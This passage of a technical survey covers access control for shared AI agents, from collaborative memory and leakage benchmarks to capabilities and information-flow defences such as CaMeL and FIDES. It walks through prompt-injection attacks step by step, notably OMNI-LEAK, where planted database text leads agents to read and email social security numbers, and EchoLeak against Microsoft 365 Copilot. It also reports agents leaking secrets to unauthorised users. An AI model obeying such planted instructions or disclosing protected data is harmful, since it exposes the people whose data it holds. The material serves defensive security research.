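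Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, divide memory into a private store for each user and a shared store. Each note carries a permanent record of when the system created it, for whom, with which agents and from which resources. When an agent searches the shared store for a user, it may use a note only if two conditions hold:

```
the user may call every agent that helped to write the note
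the current agent may use every resource that went into it
```

The system checks the permissions in force at the time of the search. If Alice loses the right to call the payroll agent, she also loses access to the notes it helped write. This is an advantage over saving a summary as an ordinary file.

But the conditions don't suit the office agent. Suppose it reads payroll.xlsx for Alice and saves a note of the total salary bill in the shared store. Bob may call the office agent, and the office agent may read the payroll, so Bob passes both tests, though neither checks whether he may read payroll.xlsx himself. The rule works if only Finance can call the agent that reads the payroll. For an agent that everyone can call, the developer should also require that the user be allowed to read every resource that went into the note.

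Rezazadeh's team ran three tests with GPT-4o. In the first, five users asked questions about 609 news articles, and sharing notes cut searches and other resource calls by up to 61% while accuracy stayed above 90% on average. Every user could see everything, so this test measured savings but not security. The second test gave four kinds of business user different rights, and sharing still reduced repeated work. In the third, the researchers gradually granted and then withdrew permissions while repeating the same 100 questions, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use.

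These were small simulations, and a language model rewrote the notes before storing them. The researchers acknowledge that the model could still breach the policy. If it saved a private detail in a note that everyone could read, the two conditions would not catch the mistake.

*AIM* (2026) applies the restriction in the search index, so a search on Bob's behalf can't return notes classified as private to Alice. This is closer to an NT check, because ordinary software excludes the note before the model sees it. It still depends on a person or model having classified the note correctly.

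Storing a user's name with a note does not by itself restrict who can read it. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation for the database company's memory product, warns developers that some searches ignore this field. It also warns against fetching a limited set of results and then removing other people's notes, because this can miss notes the user should get and doesn't create an access boundary.

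Another option is to share finished work instead of memories. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that store an agent's settings, generated code and results, but never the conversation or the log of its tool calls. If Bob loaded Alice's workspace, he would get the report without her side remarks about salaries. However, people with view-only access can also question the agent about the data behind the report, so Alice would have to make sure that data didn't include the payroll.

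### How well models keep one user's information from another

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether shared agents can remember useful facts and still withhold them from the wrong people. It contains 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people in each. At 2,218 points, somebody asks the agent a question. The agent is told who is asking and what the access rules are, but not whether the question tests its usefulness, its discretion or its compliance with an earlier request to delete something.

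The table shows the proportion of access tests that three models failed in the office histories. "Full history" means the model received everything that had happened so far. In the other two columns, software searched for relevant messages, taking the access rules into account in one column but not in the other.

| Model | Full history | Search without rules | Search with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
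| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 29.8% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 18.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 69.0% | 67.3% | 44.4% |

Adding the rules to the search helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still failed a fifth of the tests. It also correctly answered only 76% of legitimate office questions, compared with 90% when it had the full history. In the hospital histories, the same change cut its useful answers from 91% to 37% and didn't reduce violations.

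In the hospital tests that the researchers broke down by type, the agents often failed when people asked for secrets indirectly. Direct requests were not the main problem. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's record was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The agent marked its answer as redacted but confirmed which it was.

The failure rate may overstate the number of leaks, because an answer also counts as a violation if the agent doesn't formally refuse or redact it. Another model judged the answers, but its scores were within about one percentage point of human reviewers' scores. The results are still a good reason not to put a secret in the context and rely on the model to keep it. An access list on each note would have stopped many direct disclosures, but it couldn't stop an agent from inferring a secret from notes the person was allowed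 to see.

### A leak through someone with more rights

Strict access checks can also fail when the person who wants the data never asks for it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a central agent passed questions to a database agent and could ask another agent to send emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. When an ordinary user asked a question, the database agent couldn't open the private table or even find out that it existed.

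The attacker therefore used somebody else's access. In the experiment, the attacker could add text to the public table, as a junior employee might. The attack worked as follows:

1. A user with access to the private table asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in.
2. The database agent found the planted text while looking for the answer.
3. It followed the instructions there and read the private table, which the user was entitled to do.
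4. The central agent passed the data to the email agent, which sent it to the attacker.

The system used the correct person's rights at every step, so better identity switching would not have helped. In the office, anyone who can edit design.docx could try the same thing on Alice without taking part in her conversation.

Naik's team wrote ten planted texts, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

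| Model | Average number of questions for one leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one setting, no leak in the other five |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak |

Neither hiding the database's structure nor using a careful central agent gave much protection. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the central agent and GPT-4.1 mini ran the database agent, a leak took 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had reworded the planted instruction, so the stronger one no longer detected anything suspicious.

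Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data when the researchers removed the email agent and changed the attack. The planted text now told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table, which worked about once in every 78 to 500 questions, depending on database size. The researchers suspect that training had made the model more cautious about emailing strange addresses than about copying between tables. Copying between tables is the same route as the one from payroll.xlsx to summary.docx.

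Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That assumes everyone asks a question every day, has access to the private data and comes across the planted text, so a real attack would probably take longer. These models date from 2025, and current ones may leak at quite different rates. But a newer model that resists planted text more often doesn't change what the access checks allow. The researchers recommend screening what people can enter into the database and monitoring messages between agents as well as those to and from the user.

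### When Alice and Bob disagree

A shared agent can receive conflicting instructions even when nobody is attacking anyone. Suppose Alice tells it to include a cost breakdown in summary.docx, and Bob tells it to take the breakdown out. Both can write to the file, so Windows allows both changes, and the file ends up reflecting whichever instruction the agent carries out last.

The company could use a compound entry that requires Alice and Bob to request each change together, which gives each a veto. This suits a final budget or a large payment, but it would be tiresome for ordinary editing, and nothing could change while either was on holiday. It also favours whoever wrote the existing text, because the other person can't remove it alone.

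One person could instead have the final say. If Alice owned summary.docx, for example, she could remove Bob's write access, but that would be a clumsy way to settle a disagreement over one paragraph. The workspaces in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* suit this better. They separate owners, who have full control, from stewards, who can edit, and keep a colleague's draft apart from the published version. An agent could prepare Bob's version as a draft and let the owner choose.

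Memory causes similar disputes. Bob might ask the agent to forget part of a joint conversation that Alice still needs. *GateMem* measures whether agents comply with deletion requests, and GPT-5.4 with the full history failed in 4.5% of the office tests. But a better score wouldn't settle whether Bob should be able to delete something that Alice also said or relied on. The company needs a rule for that, such as letting each person delete only their own messages.

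A record of who asked for what would make these disputes easier to resolve. Bucci and colleagues give the example of Alice adding Carol to a file's access list because Bob asked her to. The log names Alice but not Bob, so if he later asks her to remove Carol, she has to rely on memory to know whether he has any say in the matter. An agent that receives dozens of requests a day from a group needs such a record even more. With one, it could tell Alice, before making a change for Bob, that the change would undo her request.

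If the company can easily reverse an edit, the agent can reasonably keep both versions and carry on. It should be more careful with actions that nobody can undo. If Alice tells it to email the summary to a customer and Bob tells it to wait, the agent should wait, because it can send the email later but can't take it back. Bob could then hold up the email indefinitely, so the company should decide in advance who can overrule him.

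## Tying rights to the task instead of the object

Suppose Alice asks her agent for a summary of the quarter's costs. The agent is allowed to read payroll.xlsx because Alice is, and to send email because it often does so for her. In design.docx, it finds a planted instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address. Windows lets the agent open the file and the mail tool's access control list lets it send the message, so the salaries leave the company without anyone exceeding their rights. Removing either right would stop the leak, but Alice needs the agent to have both for other tasks.

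### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security built a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker while displaying the answer, without the employee having to click on anything.

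Copilot read only what the employee could read, so the access control lists on the documents worked as intended. It also had no tool for sending email, so an access control list on such a tool would have made no difference. The attack got past all of Microsoft's other defences, including a filter for planted instructions and limits on outside links, so better filters might have stopped this particular attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

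An access list records who may do what to an object, but not why they are doing it or what prompted them. Siu and colleagues point out that the same request to delete a file can be routine tidying if it comes from the user and sabotage if it comes from an outside document. They would check four things before each action:

- whether the agent is pursuing a task the user authorised
- whether the action serves that task
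- whether the instruction came from an authenticated source
- whether the flow of information respects everyone's permissions

Access lists help only partly with the last of these. The source of an instruction is especially hard to check because a program would have to work out which text led the model to act, and nothing in the model's output reliably shows that. In practice, engineers can instead give the agent only the rights that one task needs, or track the data and control where it goes.

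### Handing over the file instead of its name

Hardy's compiler went wrong because the user supplied the name of the output file and the compiler supplied the right to write to it. With capabilities, a single reference does both jobs:

```
user's side:
    out = open("debug.txt", WRITE)       (checked as the user)
    run compiler(source, out)

compiler:
    write the debugging output to out
    write the statistics to stat         (a reference it already holds)
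```

If the user tries to open BILL, the first line fails, and he has no reference to give the compiler. He can't pass the name "BILL" instead, because the compiler accepts only references. The compiler no longer needs permission to write to the whole SYSX directory, and its programmers don't have to remember to switch identities, as they do with impersonation. This design also avoids a growing list of exceptions. Hardy recalls that the last time he wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

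For Alice's summary, a trusted launcher program could give the agent references that let it read payroll.xlsx and design.docx and write to summary.docx, but no reference to the mail tool. The planted sentence could still cause the model to try to send an email, but the attempt would fail.

The program around the model has to hold the references, but it can give the model short names for them, such as file_1, that work only during the task. Bucci and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a model can keep a key secret from someone who asks cleverly enough. They describe a proposal for a separate program, with no AI in it, that holds the agent's secrets and uses them on its behalf.

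The references also have to be narrow. If the launcher gives the agent one reference to the entire Finance folder and lets it pick files by name, the name and the right are separate again. Bucci and colleagues warn that this brings back the confused deputy problem.

### The argument between capabilities and access lists

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "equivalence myth" for the idea, suggested by Lampson's matrix, that access control lists and capabilities differ only in how they store rights. The paper compares the two on seven security properties and concludes that capabilities are much better at supporting least privilege and avoiding confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that the two are fundamentally different in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

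The matrix doesn't show how a program comes to use a right. Under an access list, a program that names an object automatically uses whatever rights its identity has. Under capabilities, the program must present a particular reference, so a right it received for one purpose doesn't silently apply to another.

*ACLs don't* (Close, 2009) makes an argument that fits agents even better. It claims that access lists can't make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as a request passes from one to the next. One example is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as her bank. The bank recognises her login and carries out the request, although the hostile page caused it. The payroll leak works the same way, with the agent in place of the browser and design.docx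 in place of the page.

Close's claim doesn't hold for every system with access control lists. The compound names developed at Digital and the program chains in Singularity record more than two parties, but only the users and programs that passed on a request. Neither would include someone who merely wrote a document that the agent read.

The usual way to make a capability revocable is to put a small forwarding program between the holder and the object. Alice's launcher would give the agent a reference to the forwarder, which would pass its requests on to payroll.xlsx. When Alice cancelled the task, the forwarder would stop, and the agent and any sub-agent using the same reference would lose access. Critics have long objected that an owner can't take capabilities back, but Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* argues that earlier "proofs" of this considered only who held which references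 and ignored what programs like the forwarder could do.

In a 2015 mailing-list thread named after the *Myths* paper, Bill Frantz quoted Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper answers each objection with a new extension to the capability model. Peter Gutmann wrote in the same thread that anyone can "demolish" myths with well-chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice. They have a point about revocation, because a forwarder helps only if somebody installed it before handing over the reference, whereas an administrator can delete an entry from an access list at any time, even if open handles delay the effect.

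Reviewing who can read payroll.xlsx is also easier with an access list than with capabilities, especially if holders can pass their capabilities on. A complete log of delegations would help. Bucci and colleagues want it to record who gave what to whom and when, and to keep track of revoked delegations until they would have expired. With an access list, Alice shares a file by adding a line, but Purdue University's lecture slides on capabilities treat ordinary sharing as an open question.

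The access list seems the better choice for employees because their rights may last for years and the company needs to review them. An agent may need its rights for only twenty minutes, so limiting how many it has matters more than reviewing them, and capabilities make that easier.

### Adding a purpose, a depth limit and cancellation

DelegateGuard, the monitor built by Tran-Truong and colleagues, attaches more conditions to a capability. A trusted program turns Alice's request into a grant, which might look like this for the summary:

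```
holder:        office-agent
purpose:       quarterly-summary
data labels:   payroll, design
operations:    read, transform, transmit, delegate
destinations:  summary.docx
depth:         1
revoked:       no
```

Whenever the agent tries to move data, DelegateGuard checks every line of the grant. The agent must be the holder, and the purpose, data, operation and destination must all fall within the grant. The agent can create a narrower grant for a sub-agent, but that grant must have a smaller depth. Here the sub-agent's grant has a depth of zero, so the sub-agent can't delegate further. If Alice cancels the task, DelegateGuard revokes the grant and every grant below it. A sub-agent waiting in a queue then can't use its old rights when it starts.

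Bucci and colleagues argue that limiting further delegation is a mistake, because a blocked agent can still lend its credentials or pass on requests for someone else, which makes the log misleading. DelegateGuard reduces this problem by tying each grant to one holder and checking messages between agents, but it can check only the traffic that developers route through it.

Tran-Truong's team compared it with simpler defences on five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code. Many of the 26 attacks in the first column were designed to stay within the agent's granted rights.

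| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, out of 5 | Wrong data sent to a permitted destination, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard was no better at preventing leaks than a plain list of destinations, but it was better at stopping cancelled tasks and at keeping the wrong data out of a permitted destination. All three of its leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's normal output was a comment that outsiders could read.

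The same weakness appeared in longer trials with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard to 9 of 45 with it, and all nine were in code review. The agent still completed every legitimate task. The researchers designed both the workflows and the attacks, so the figures mainly show which kinds of misuse the design can stop.

DelegateGuard checks the purpose line only by comparing text, so quarterly-summary/format counts as part of quarterly-summary. It doesn't check whether an action helps with the summary. Attempts to exploit the purpose line failed in the tests because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

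Those limits depend on the original grant. When the researchers added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control approaches the problem from the side of the data. The system attaches labels to each piece of data, carries them over to anything made from it, and checks them before the data leaves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read the data and another for whether the system trusts its source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the labels combine as follows:

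```
readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
trusted(result) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)
```

Suppose Dana, Alice's colleague in Finance, can read both the payroll and the design.

| | Readers | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| payroll.xlsx | Alice, Dana | yes |
| design.docx | Alice, Bob, Dana | no |
| Anything made from both | Alice, Dana | no |

The system then applies two rules to a tool such as send_email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Under trusted action, the decision to send the message must rest only on trusted data. Under permitted flow, every recipient must be allowed to read the contents. A company can require both rules or accept a message that satisfies either one.

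| The agent tries to email payroll data | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Either rule is enough | Both rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to Dana, at Alice's request | yes | yes | sent | sent |
| to an outside auditor, at Alice's request | yes | no | sent | refused |
| to Dana, after reading design.docx | no | yes | sent | refused |
| to an outsider, after reading design.docx | no | no | refused | refused |

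Both policies stop the attack in the last row. The policy that accepts either rule seems more practical for an office, because Alice can still deliberately send something to an outsider. In the third row, the planted text might have prompted the email, but the risk is small because Dana could have read the payroll anyway.

Once the agent reads design.docx, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted. The set of readers can also shrink with each new file and never grows back. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of a multi-agent system and how its developers distribute the tools strongly affect how much useful work label creep prevents. But it concluded that better design alone can't fully avoid the loss, so the system also needs a safe way to relax labels.

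### How CaMeL and FIDES handle the payroll

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reduces label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of it. One model, the planner, sees Alice's request but none of the files. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, such as this:

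```
salaries = read_file("payroll.xlsx")
design   = read_file("design.docx")
total    = ask_reader("Add up the salaries", salaries)
notes    = ask_reader("Summarise the cost notes", design)
write_file("summary.docx", total, notes)
```

A second model, the reader, handles the contents of the files but has no tools. The planted sentence in design.docx reaches only the reader, so it might corrupt the notes but can't add a send_email step to the plan. It can't change the total either, because the reader calculates the total in a separate call that doesn't include design.docx.

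An attacker might still tamper with the data that a legitimate step uses. If Alice asked the agent to email the summary to the project lead named in design.docx, the plan would include send_email, and the attacker could change the name in the document. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers and checks the tags at each tool call, so the company could forbid the agent from emailing an address taken from design.docx. The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities", although they are labels and don't themselves give access to anything.

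FIDES, a system Costa's team built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It puts untrusted results in variables, so the planner receives a name such as #read_file_0 instead of the text. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

Some tasks fall in between. Alice might want the agent to revise the cost summary only if design.docx says the project is over budget. FIDES can put that question to a separate model restricted to answering yes or no. A sentence planted in the document could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions to the planner, so a company might let the planner act on the answer.

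CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, and Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their program converts the plan into a map of every path it could take, then tests the map against rules about the order of events. A company could, for example, require approval for any email the agent sends after reading the payroll. If a path breaks a rule, the program shows it to the planner, which can write a new plan. This check can catch steps that are each allowed but harmful together. The program simplifies loops, so it may block some safe plans.

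### The cost in completed tasks

Costa's team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text without enforcing the rules reduced this to 21, and no attack succeeded when the rules were enforced. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
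| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed some tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, but it still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. It did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

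CaMeL shows a similar pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's published code, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL's planner often wrote valid programs that left the job unfinished. These results depend partly on how well the model writes the whole plan in advance.

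The protection also depends on the rules. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks that falsified data succeeded under CaMeL's normal setting and none under its strict one, but complete rules are hard to write for real workplaces. They are even harder to write for agents that click on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's split between two models to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but false buttons could still make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

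Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons overstate how much flow control hurts an agent's performance. An ordinary agent gets its high scores by acting freely, but many real agents have to ask a person before every important step. They therefore counted the tasks that each agent completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every important step completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

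Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If Alice receives a to-do list with ten items by email, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if she overlooks a malicious instruction planted in the email, the agent will trust that too. Prudentia assumes that people will make the right decision, which seems optimistic given how readily users approve prompts.

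Flow control can also help an agent finish its work, since hidden instructions no longer distract it. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules on data flow raised average task completion on AgentDojo by 12.7% across five models and made attacks less successful. However, the rules blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5, which could already complete nearly every task.

### When one task needs both the payroll and email

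Suppose Alice asks the agent to email an outside auditor the total salary bill and a short explanation of how salaries affect the cost of the new design. The agent needs payroll.xlsx, design.docx and send_email for the same job. A capability can restrict the mail tool to the auditor's address, so a planted instruction can't make the agent email anyone else. But the capability can't stop the agent from including every individual salary in the message.

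CaMeL can protect the total by calculating it without design.docx. The explanation is harder to protect because the reader model has to read both files in the same call, which puts the planted sentence alongside the salaries. The labels would show that the auditor may not read payroll data, but Alice has asked for an exception. If that exception covers everything derived from the payroll, it also covers the individual salaries.

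*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a narrower exception that allows a particular text to be released once to a particular recipient, and applies only to the versions of the files that went into that text. Alice would read the finished email and approve exactly that message. Approving each message is reasonable for an occasional report to an auditor, but not for fifty emails a day.

Even correct labels don't prevent every leak. If the agent invites Bob to a meeting only when the Finance payroll is over budget, Bob can infer from an invitation that it is. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such inferences, because doing so would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

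Someone also has to assign the labels. For its tests, Costa's team marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't do the same for future attacks because it has no list of them. Trusting too much data may let an attack through, while trusting too little will stall much of the agent's work. *APPA* (2026) lets a company start with labels on only some of its tools, but its guarantees cover only established labels.

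Purpose is harder to write down than a label, because the agent may discover what the task requires only while doing it. Around 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks required the agent to read something before it could know what to do next. Many of the banking tasks consisted of following instructions in a file, which flow control is meant to treat as untrusted.

Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs the right to move money, but it could also use that right to put the money into a risky investment. Its owner can limit the payees and amounts, but then has to keep those limits up to date.

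### Building on Windows lists

Neither remedy requires a company to give up its access lists. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends flow labels as an additional layer above least-privilege access control. Windows already has something close to a capability too, in the handle that a program receives when it opens a file. A trusted launcher could use handles as follows:

1. Running as Alice, it opens payroll.xlsx for reading only, and Windows checks the file's DACL against her token.
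2. It copies the handle into the process that runs the agent's tools, which sits in a container with no access to her files.
3. The tools read the payroll through the handle but can't open any other file of hers by name.
4. When the task ends, the launcher closes the container, and the handle disappears with it.

This arrangement adds nothing to the file's DACL, so a crash leaves no temporary entry to clean up. It also works for design.docx, which Alice can read but whose DACL she can't edit. The administrator can still see from the DACL which people may read the payroll, and the launcher's log would show which tasks received a handle.

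For flow control, the access lists can supply many of the labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests inferring labels from the access lists of the underlying system. On Windows, the program that runs send_email could keep a record of the files that went into a message and check them before sending it:

```
for each file that went into the message:
    for each recipient:
        if Windows would not let the recipient read the file: REFUSE
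```

The agent could then send payroll figures to Dana but not to Bob or to an address outside the company. The check would use the current lists, so it would account for Dana leaving Finance. If an old folder were mistakenly open to every employee, the agent could mail its contents to any of them, but still not to an outsider.

The lists are less useful for deciding which text to trust. The DACL on design.docx shows who can change the file, and a company could treat the file as untrusted if anyone outside a small group can change it. But Alice might paste a supplier's email into a document that only she can edit. The DACL would show her as the only possible author, so the software would also have to record where the pasted text came from.
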